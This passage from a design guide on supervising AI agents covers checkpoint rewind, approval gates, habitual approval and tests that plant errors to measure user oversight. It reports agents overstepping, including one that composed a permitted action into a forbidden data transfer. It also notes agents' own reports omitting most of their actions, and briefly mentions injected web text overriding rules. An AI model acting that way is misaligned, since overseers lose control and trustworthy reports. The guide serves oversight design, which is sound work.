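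*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more complete systems. It saves the agent's context and workspace files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier point, restore both, and continue with a note about what went wrong. In one task, an agent had to catalogue image files, including six deliberately broken ones that it was supposed to leave unchanged. The agent ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting and overwrote those six files. An agent without rewind made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the originals back but lost its earlier repairs. With AgentRewind, the agent recovered the originals and kept its repairs by returning to the point just before the mistake.

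AgentRewind recovered from 30% of 50 states in which an agent had repeatedly failed, compared with 8% for simply continuing. But it restores only files in the workspace, so it can't undo network requests or changes to outside services and running programs.

Developers also can't assume that an agent framework's rewind function will restore all of their application's data. Su and colleagues point out that the rewind function in Google's Agent Development Kit restores a session, but not information stored for the user or the whole application, or anything in outside systems. If the donor portal stored its tags at the application level, rewinding the session would remove the conversation about the tags but leave the tags in place.

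### Checkpoints in coding tools

Coding agents are the most common products in which users can restore a state that a model has changed. They save *checkpoints*, points to which the user can return. Anthropic documents how Claude Code's development kit backs up a file before the model changes it with one of its editing tools, and makes each of the user's prompts a restore point. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a snapshot of the project's files every time the agent changes a file or runs a command. Command Code and CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* document similar features:

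| Tool | What happens to the conversation | What a restore can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The user can rewind it separately from the code | Files changed by shell commands, and edits by subagents |
| CodeBuddy | The user can restore the conversation, the code or both | Files changed by shell commands |
| Cline | It stays when the user restores the code | Anything outside the project's files |
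| Command Code | The tool removes the selected message and everything after it | Files larger than 10 MB |

jaan.to's *Checkpointing* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's guide, describes the separate options for Claude Code. Subagents are helpers that the main agent delegates work to.

Rewinding may not undo changes the agent makes through shell commands, which can surprise users because they see all of these changes as the agent's work. If the agent deletes a paragraph with its editing tool, rewinding brings the paragraph back. If it deletes the whole file with the command `rm`, rewinding may not restore the file, because the backup system never recorded the deletion. The donor portal would have the same gap if its developer gave the model a tool for running database commands directly. The log would not record changes made that way, so the undo button could not reverse them.

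Cline records more changes because it takes a snapshot after commands as well as edits. It tells users that "The cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero" and suggests letting the agent work fast instead of reviewing every change first. This advice is reasonable for mistakes confined to the project's files, but restoring a snapshot won't reverse a command that emptied a remote database or published a package.

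Kiro, another coding tool, lets users compare different states of their files as well as restore them. Comparing states would be useful in the donor portal too. Before restoring yesterday's version, the user could see that doing so would remove two filters, 18 tags and a note they had written that morning.

### Updating the model's context after an undo

Like any manual change, an undo leaves the conversation out of date. After the user removes the age filter, the model may still title its next chart "Donors aged 65 and over" even though the list now includes all 50 donors with liver samples.

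Zhuang and colleagues measured what happens when a system restores only some of what it should. They ran 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4 and removed one part of AgentRewind at a time:

| What the agent gets when it rewinds | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Earlier files, earlier context and a note on the failed attempt | 87.8% |
| Earlier files and the note, but the current context | 65.9% |
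| Earlier files and earlier context, but no note | 51.2% |
| Earlier context and the note, but the current files | 43.9% |
| No rewind at all | 62.2% |

Restoring the context without the files was much worse than never rewinding, presumably because the model then worked from a description that no longer matched the files. Leaving out the note was also worse than never rewinding, since the agent could repeat its mistake. These agents decided when to rewind, so the percentages don't apply to a person pressing undo. A person can also supply the missing note by typing what went wrong.

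Restoring an earlier state doesn't help if the cause of the error remains. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs. It judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was judged to be in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again. The researchers haven't yet checked these judgements against human ones, so the exact split is uncertain.

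Erasing the context can also cause new damage. Suppose the agent pays for the samples and the user then rewinds to before the payment. The payment still stands, but the model's context no longer includes it, so the agent may pay again. Giving each operation a unique identifier normally prevents duplicates, but Wang and colleagues point out that a model writes a new request after a restore, which may differ from the original and so get a different identifier. The portal therefore needs a record of outside effects that rewinding doesn't erase.

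For the donor portal, it's simplest to keep the conversation and add to it. The old messages stay visible, with the label "undone" beside the request that the user reversed. Along with the current state that it sends before each reply, the portal tells the model what the undo did and didn't reverse:

```
Undone by the user:   age filter (65 and over)
Active filters:       organ: liver
Records:              18 donors still tagged "shortlisted"
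Not reversed:         email to the tissue bank, sent 10:51
```

If the portal keeps long-term memories, it should check those as well. A saved note that this user considers 65 old would bring the filter back in the next session, even though the user had removed it.

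## Deciding which changes need approval first

Undo can't take back an email, so the user needs a chance to stop it before it goes out. An *approval gate* makes a proposed change wait for the user's consent. But requiring approval for every change would slow people down, and they might stop reading the prompts, so designers have to choose which changes need approval.

### Sorting changes by what a mistake would cost

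A designer can ask three questions about each operation that the model can perform:

1. Can the software restore the previous state exactly?
2. How much harm would a mistake do before someone noticed and fixed it?
3. How many people does the change affect besides the user?

If a change is reversible and affects only the user, the portal should apply it and show the result. If a reversible change alters records that other people use, the portal should preview it before applying it. The portal should wait for approval if the software can't reverse the change and a mistake could hurt someone, or if serious harm could happen before anyone reversed it.

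Here are three requests about the same 18 donors. The email is about a new study and goes to the donors, or to the next of kin of those who have died.

| | Filter | Bulk edit from "available" to "reserved" | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible? | Yes | Yes, if the portal saved the old values | No |
| Harm if wrong | The user sees the wrong list for a while | Colleagues pass over samples they could have used | People get a confusing or upsetting message |
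| People affected | The user | Everyone who uses the records | 18 people outside the portal |
| Outcome | Apply and show | Preview, then apply | Wait for approval |

For the bulk edit, the portal can list the 18 rows with "available → reserved" in each, then apply the edit after ten seconds unless the user stops it. A previewed change goes ahead if the user does nothing, because they can still undo it, but a gated change goes ahead only if the user approves it.

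Whether a change needs approval can depend on how many records it affects. Editing one record hardly needs a preview, but an edit to all the donors should wait for approval because nobody can check 200 rows in ten seconds. The call's arguments matter too. Emailing the list to the user's own address is irreversible but harmless, so it doesn't need approval. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers add a condition that checks a call's arguments and pauses only some calls.

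In *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, Holloran (2026) sorts actions similarly and recommends putting the rules in the application's code. If the rules are only in the model's instructions, text from a web page or support ticket could make the model ignore them.

Developers should also classify their functions by hand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model label tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting, using only their descriptions. In a simulation, rules that blocked whole categories missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped.

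### What an approval gate has to show

The gate for the email could look like this:

```
Send this email to 18 people?

Before the application sends the message "A new study of liver samples", an approval screen could show that it will go to 18 donors or next of kin outside the portal, with links to view their names and read the full message. The screen could also show that the model chose the recipients by organ (liver) and age (65 and over, its interpretation of "old"). It could then warn that sending can't be undone, though the user could send a correction.

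[Send to 18 people]    [Edit]    [Don't send]
```

The approval request shows the exact arguments, the affected records, the consequence and whether the user can undo the change. Ordinary code should fill in these details. In an example from Holloran, code compares a refund with the original order and displays "Refund $940.00 of $94.00". The model's own explanation, that it is processing the customer's refund, would hide the error.

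Many prompts show much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews approval designs and finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file damage by agents, 31 of which involved uninformative prompts. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever is in that script. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action.

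An approval prompt may also need to show earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that it breaks the restriction.

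They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests. Half of the requests broke a restriction.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restrictions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
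| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of the consequence statement is less certain. Only 20 people saw each version, and the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer forbidden approvals to 3.8 more. Real users would see far fewer forbidden requests, so they would probably be less alert than these volunteers.

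### Approving an edited version

A user who likes the email but wants to send it only to donors aged 70 and over shouldn't have to reject it and start again. LangChain lets a reviewer approve a call, edit its arguments, reject it with feedback, or answer it if it contains a question for the reviewer. *Laravel AI SDK Ships a Human-in-the-Loop API* (Van Johnson, 2026) describes a similar feature in another toolkit and gives the example of a reviewer who lowers a refund to $25 before approving it.

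LangChain warns that a large edit may cause the model to rethink its approach and run the tool again. By default, it adds a note telling the model that a reviewer replaced the call. The donor portal should add this note too, and check for duplicates before it sends anything.

An approval should cover only the version the user saw. If the model later rewrites the message or adds a recipient, the user hasn't agreed to the new email, so the portal must cancel the approval and ask again. UK payment rules already work like this. Under Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the code that authorises a payment is specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates it. The ai-tool-guard toolkit does something similar by calculating a *hash*, a short fingerprint, of the tool's name and arguments. If the arguments change, the hash no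 longer matches.

A matching hash isn't always enough. Suppose the recipients are "everyone tagged shortlisted", and a colleague tags three more donors after the user approves. The arguments haven't changed, but the email would now go to 21 people instead of 18. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem *stale consent*. It proposes working out the effect before asking the user, then checking just before execution that the effect is still within what they approved. The portal should therefore get approval for a fixed list of 18 addresses.

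### Approving a plan

Users can also approve a plan before the model starts work. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype from Microsoft Research that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The prototype first writes a plan as a list of steps in plain language. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in the chat, then presses "Accept Plan". If the prototype needs a new plan partway through, the user has to accept that one too.

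Some actions still need separate approval. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, while scrolling never does. For "maybe" actions, such as clicking a button, a language model judges whether to ask the user.

Twelve people tried the system. They often edited plans to add their own preferences, though the agent didn't always follow the changes. Several wanted to approve payments, and one mentioned emails, but six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves.

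Users who can edit a plan may still miss what's wrong with it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people did six simulated tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, with an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. Some could edit the plan, some could correct each step as it ran, some could do both, and some neither.

The researchers counted trust in a plan as appropriate if a person trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. The average score was 0.50 or 0.51 in all four groups. Three of the six original plans were flawed, so someone who trusted every plan would also have scored 0.50. Among people who couldn't edit, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan.

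Editing also lowered the average quality of all three good plans, from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 out of 5. It improved one flawed plan, which had put two currency transactions into a single step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction when users couldn't edit the plan. With editing, 10% to 13% of users got the right result. Planning also increased users' mental load.

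The plans' strict format, which was unfamiliar to participants, may have caused some of the damage. A current model would also write better plans, but users could easily trust its flawed ones too. In one task, planning a trip to Japan, correcting individual steps raised the success rate from 6% to 23% for people who hadn't edited the plan.

A plan that includes "email the donors" lets the user remove that step early. The user still needs to approve the email before it is sent, because the model may not have chosen the recipients or written the message when it shows the plan.

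### Habitual approval

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve nearly all the prompts they see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an acceptance rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. This doesn't prove that users aren't reading the prompts, since most of the commands are probably safe, and users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents.

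A better test is to include a prompt that people should reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with this check, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also reported that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

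Smaller studies also suggest that people often don't read prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Of the 290 reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval.

### Frequent approval or better undo

The main argument for frequent approval is that users can undo only the mistakes they notice, whereas an approval step shows them every change before it happens. Yan provides some support. In that study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task.

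| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Fewer prompts evidently didn't make people more careful. People who set rules chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. But 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, and the groups weren't fully randomised because Yan recruited extra people only for the group that set rules.

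The argument for fewer prompts is partly about time. Suppose a long task in the donor portal takes 100 actions, 5 of them irreversible, and each prompt takes 6 seconds:

```
Approve every action:               100 × 6 s  =  600 s  =  10 minutes
Approve only irreversible actions:    5 × 6 s  =   30 s
```

The real share of irreversible actions may be even lower. According to Darwin AI's summary of an Anthropic study, only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, although nearly half of their tool use was for software engineering, where changes are unusually easy to reverse.

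With only five prompts, the user has time to read them properly. People took 33 seconds with the most informative prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues, and at that rate five prompts would take less than three minutes.

The other 95 prompts, all for reversible changes, take 570 seconds. If three of those changes are wrong and the user catches errors at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, the user will catch 0.4 errors on average. That is 23 minutes of prompts for each error caught, even though the user could undo most such errors in seconds after noticing them.

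Asking for approval before applying a filter wouldn't help much, because users often need to see the result before they can judge it. For changes like this, clearly showing what changed and letting users undo it is better than requiring approval.

The email still needs the user's approval, but removing the other prompts won't make users review it reliably. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in six. The portal should therefore add protections that don't depend on the user's attention. In simulated attacks by Hossain and colleagues, an automated gate that tracked where each file's contents came from reduced forbidden actions from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while the agent completed 100 legitimate tasks instead of 104. The donor portal could also keep the 30-second delay before each email goes out, and refuse to contact anyone who has withdrawn consent,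 even if the user approves the email.

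## Testing whether users notice and correct errors

Designers can test the rest of an interface the way Anthropic tested its approval prompts, by planting mistakes and counting how many people notice and fix them.

Many evaluations measure satisfaction rather than whether users notice errors. *AdaLens* (2026) presents a tool for monitoring long data analyses. Twelve students used it for a 15-minute set of tasks, filled in a standard usability questionnaire and gave interviews. This kind of study can show whether people find a tool confusing, but not whether they would catch a wrong result.

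If the donor portal sets the minimum age to 56 instead of 65, a user who misses the error finishes sooner than one who stops to fix it, feels just as confident and sees nothing to complain about. Poor disclosure could therefore improve an interface's scores for speed, confidence and satisfaction.

### Three studies of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that shows users a plan to accept before it starts. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both the first and second studies.

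In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plans, take over its browser and try again. The researchers then checked the results, leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Wrong results | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Add a pizza to a shopping cart | 1 of 9 | An item was missing from the cart |
| Save all of a website's tuna appetizers to a file | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the relevant recipes |
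| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed the price of a youth ticket |

The one failure with the shopping cart shows why an interface should read the state back from the application. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The log, a running text description of the agent's steps, listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, although the cart in the browser contained only two.

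In the aquarium task, the agent guessed the youth price in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Noticing an error and correcting it therefore need separate measures. Some participants also noticed a problem and left it uncorrected. One saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and thought that was probably good enough. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

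For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays of the agent's work. A *flowchart* showed the main steps. A *citation* summary explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements the answer had to meet, with a check mark beside each completed requirement. Participants judged three finished answers with each display, two wrong and one correct.

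| Display | Right about wrong answers | Right about correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this more likely, since searching the right website is a sensible step even if the agent then misreads the page. Each display had its own three questions, so some of the difference between displays may come from easier questions. The researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a right response for some questions.

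The final study compared Magentic-UI's original display with a new design that linked the specification to the agent's detailed steps. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each version, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and average confidence scores.

| | Original display | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
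| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores and adjusts for small samples. They treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

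- Time to find an error fell (g = −0.65), with a 95% interval from −1.54 to 0.12.
- Accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18), with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94.
- Confidence in missed errors rose (g = 0.85), with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88.

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People caught the same number of errors with the new design as with the old one, but were more confident about the ones they missed. A designer who measured only speed and confidence would have considered the new design a clear success.

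The check marks may have caused some of this confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly described as complete got a green check mark. In the donor portal, ordinary code should read the state and add any check marks based on it.

Participants could also use the browser freely, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday use.

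### Checks that can't reveal the error

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) began *Looks Fine to Me* by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI. The users said they checked less when they were rushed, when little was at stake or when the model had been doing well. Some realised only afterwards that they had stopped evaluating its work.

The researchers then had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. For each person, the agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained a silent error in two others. In the remaining two, the code failed the supplied tests and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants had to pass those tests before submitting their work, but the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

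People generally recognised the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent errors (39%). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the error remained. They spent longer on the tasks where they fixed a silent error (10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8), so a faster time can mean that people have stopped checking. In the Magentic-UI study, by contrast, people got faster without catching fewer errors, so speed isn't a reliable measure of whether people are checking.

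Nearly everyone did some checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Step | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more errors without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28.

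Many of the unsuccessful checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code for calculating a customer's balance ignored refunds. Rerunning an example without a refund couldn't expose the error, but after entering a charge and an equal refund, the user would see the full charge as the balance instead of zero.

The same applies to filters. If the portal has dropped the liver filter, a user can read the whole list, confirm that every donor is at least 65 and still miss the error. Opening a few donors' sample records would be much more useful.

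The 39% rate depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. The share that people fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. Beginners fixed 17% of the errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

People also became more alert during the study. They fixed 28% of the silent errors in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it's weak evidence about how quickly alertness fades. But a test that plants one error after another could easily overestimate how many errors people catch in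 normal work.

### How data analysts check a model's work

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) studied tasks closer to filtering. They gave 22 professionals analyses from Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that answers questions about data by writing code. Most of the analyses contained a real mistake. Participants could read the explanation and code, and could sort and filter the original, intermediate and final tables.

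In 41 of 52 reviews, people began by examining what the AI had done. They often turned to the data only after noticing a possible problem. Reviewing in that order can miss errors, because a sensible procedure can still produce the wrong result. One analyst used the AI's explanation and code to work out what answer to expect, then accepted the wrong answer because it matched. The AI had counted units returned instead of distinct products.

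In another task, the AI looked for the top-rated Nivea products but left out those listed under "Nivea Men". The filter was a reasonable reading of the request, and the mistake became obvious only when people looked at the other values in the table. If some samples in the donor portal were labeled "left lobe of liver", the entry "organ: liver" would look correct in the filter bar, but the list would leave those donors out. The portal could show similar values that the filter excludes.

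*Vibe Analysis* (2026) asked 18 people who make data visualizations how they verify a model's output. Eight looked for something visibly wrong, five made spot checks, five looked at descriptive statistics and three compared the result with the raw data. Checking the youngest donor's age would probably expose a cutoff of 56, but looking for something visibly wrong wouldn't, because a list that includes people in their late fifties looks normal.

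Warnings don't necessarily get users to attend to the most common mistakes either. *MUSE* (2026) tested an interface that flags possible mistakes by data-science agents. Unverified assumptions about the structure of the data made up 56% of the mistakes, yet participants paid relatively little attention to warnings about how the agent had interpreted the data's subject and structure. They revised the work in response to two such warnings and asked about one. This is the kind of warning that would alert a user that the portal had filtered on the wrong age field.

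### Fewer errors or better corrections

An interface can reduce mistakes in the final result by preventing them or by helping people correct them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, in which 48 people supervised agents on live websites using four strategies. The strategies differed in how much people delegated and how closely they were involved.

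Strategies based on plans reduced the number of problematic actions agents took, but didn't as reliably improve people's ability to correct the ones they could see. No strategy scored best on every subjective measure. Chen and colleagues conclude that people need to recognise when their judgement is required, as well as have the controls to intervene.

In the donor portal, a plan might prevent the model from using the wrong age field, but it wouldn't help someone notice a wrong filter that is already active. Testers should therefore put the same errors in both versions of an interface when measuring whether users correct them, and separately count how often errors occur in ordinary use.

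Reviewing a finished change is only part of supervision. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) also set limits for the agent in advance, planned with it and watched it work. A test of finished changes doesn't measure how well an interface supports those activities.

### How far these results apply to filters

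The samples are small. In the final Magentic-UI study, people caught 54% of the errors with each display. Even if we treat the 24 judgements per display as independent, the 95% interval for each rate runs from about 35% to 72%, so the study might not have detected a considerable improvement or decline in error-catching with the new design.

A filter such as "age 65 and over" is much easier to read than the Python functions and records of dozens of browser actions in these studies, so people may catch more wrong filters than the results suggest. But study participants know they are being watched, while a portal user might only glance at a plausible list, so portal users may also catch fewer.

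Research on database queries comes closer to showing whether users notice and correct errors, but it doesn't settle the question. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) tested existing ways of finding and repairing wrong queries with 26 people. These methods had trouble with the errors that the newer models of the time made on complex data, though those models are now old. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) studied people who could read database queries, but its data couldn't show whether they caught a query that was wrong but gave no warning. It proposes deliberately including such queries in a future study.

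### Planting errors in the donor portal

A designer can run this kind of test on a copy of the portal's data:

1. **Set tasks with a definite answer.** Nobody can say that a cutoff of 65 is wrong for "old donors". Instead, give participants a study protocol that requires donors aged 65 or over at donation with at least one liver sample, and ask them to submit a list. Don't tell them how many donors to expect, because the count would give the errors away.
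2. **Collect realistic errors.** The portal's own logs are the best source. *When to Intervene?* (2026) also provides 1,403 errors that agents made while browsing the web and editing documents and spreadsheets.
3. **Plant the error in the operation.** After the model responds, replace its operation with the prepared one and let the interface display it as usual. Keep the model's original reply, because a real model would often describe its wrong change as correct.
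4. **Include plenty of correct changes.** Someone who rejects everything will catch every error. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) explains how to separate a person's ability to distinguish signal from noise from a general tendency to report a signal.
5. **Let people work normally.** Asking "is this correct?" after every change prompts them to check. Compare the list they submit with the correct one, and record whether they mentioned or tried to fix each error. Afterwards, ask about the errors they left in place, since some people may have noticed and decided not to bother.
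6. **Change one thing between versions.** Both versions need the same errors, with the order varied so that one doesn't always come after people have become suspicious. If each person uses both versions, give them different tasks in each.

The mix of errors should cover different parts of the interface:

| Planted error | Where the user could notice it |
|---|---|
| Minimum age of 56 instead of 65 | The value in the filter |
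| Age at diagnosis instead of age at donation | The name of the field |
| No liver filter | A gap in the list of filters |
| Samples labelled "left lobe of liver" left out | The organ values that the filter excludes |
| A filter for men left over from an earlier request | The list of filters, or a chart by sex |

Labelling each error by type shows which part of the display needs work. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) inserted known types of error into similar-length explanations of maths problems to test whether some interfaces made certain types easier to detect.

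At the end of the test, the designer should tell participants about the planted errors so that nobody leaves with a false idea of how reliable the portal is.

### A test with 240 changes

Suppose 24 people each review ten changes, three of them wrong. That makes 240 changes, of which 72 are wrong and 168 are correct. These results are invented:

| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors noticed | 54 of 72 | 75% |
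| Errors corrected | 45 of 72 | 62.5% |
| Correct changes spoiled | 12 of 168 | 7.1% |
| Wrong changes left after review | 39 of 240 | 16.25% |
| Wrong changes with no review | 72 of 240 | 30% |

The 39 wrong changes consist of the errors people didn't correct and the correct changes they spoiled:

```
(72 − 45) + 12  =  27 + 12  =  39
39 / 240        =  16.25%
```

People failed to notice 18 errors, and noticed another nine without correcting them. Showing the model's changes more clearly could help people notice the 18. They may have left the other nine because of a problem with the controls, or because they didn't think the errors were worth fixing. People also replaced 12 correct changes with wrong ones, which is easy to miss if the test counts only errors caught. For example, someone might see a correct filter on `age_value`, wrongly assume that it means age at diagnosis, and switch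 to another field.

Now suppose another 24 people test a version that adds a large warning to every filter the model sets. They notice 63 errors and correct 54, but spoil 30 correct changes:

| | Original version | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Errors noticed | 75% | 87.5% |
| Errors corrected | 62.5% | 75% |
| Correct changes spoiled | 7.1% | 17.9% |
| Wrong changes left after review | 16.25% | 20% |

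The warnings help people catch more errors but leave more wrong changes overall. Even with 72 planted errors per version, the 95% interval for the difference in the share of errors noticed runs from about 0 to 25 percentage points. The true interval is wider because each person's three judgements aren't independent. The designer would need more participants before treating the difference as established.

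These error rates also can't be applied directly to normal use. If only 2% of the model's changes were wrong, 1,000 changes would include 20 errors. At the original version's rates, people would correct about 12 of them but spoil 70 of the 980 correct changes. Review would reduce the number of errors only if more than about 10% of the model's changes were wrong.

Real users would probably spoil fewer changes than that and also catch fewer errors, since they would have less reason to be suspicious. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events, which are among the cases where oversight matters most. So it's worth running a second test with longer sessions and only one or two errors per person.

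The count also gives a wrong filter the same weight as an email sent to the wrong families, even though the harm differs, so the designer should report results separately for each kind of action.

### Signs of failing disclosure in usage logs

After the portal launches, its logs can show where people might be having trouble. None of these signs is conclusive:

| Sign | How disclosure might be failing | What else it could mean |
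|---|---|---|
| A user repeats or rewords a request | They couldn't tell that the first one had worked | They saw a wrong result, or wanted to try another cutoff |
| A user resets every filter | They lost track of which filters were active | They finished one task and started another |
| Nobody touches an adjustment widget | They didn't see it or didn't realise they could change it | The default was right |
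| A user undoes a change immediately | The change affected more than they expected | The display helped them catch an error |
| A user exports a list within seconds | They didn't check it | Two short filters were easy to check |
| A user asks which filters are active | They couldn't find the filter bar | They prefer typing to looking |

The amount of activity is also an ambiguous sign of attention. In the Python study, people typed during a smaller share of the time on tasks where they fixed a silent error. They may have been reading or thinking, but a log would look much the same if they had stepped away. Short prompts can come from someone who isn't paying attention or from someone who knows exactly what to ask for.

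Detailed logs make some signs easier to interpret. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* recommends recording the model's first query and every later edit, which shows how often users repair a wrong query or break a correct one. If a user of the donor portal types "only men" twice, the designer can check the log to see whether the first request set the filter. The user may not have seen the filter if it was set, but evidently noticed the error if it wasn't.

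The logs alone still can't show which errors nobody noticed. Someone other than the original user could therefore review a random sample of exported lists each month, comparing the typed requests with the filters that were active. The reviewer should work from the action log and the saved state, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' own reports mention only about one action in eleven. The review would show that a liver filter had been dropped, but not whether someone who typed "old" would have preferred an age cutoff of 70 instead of 65.
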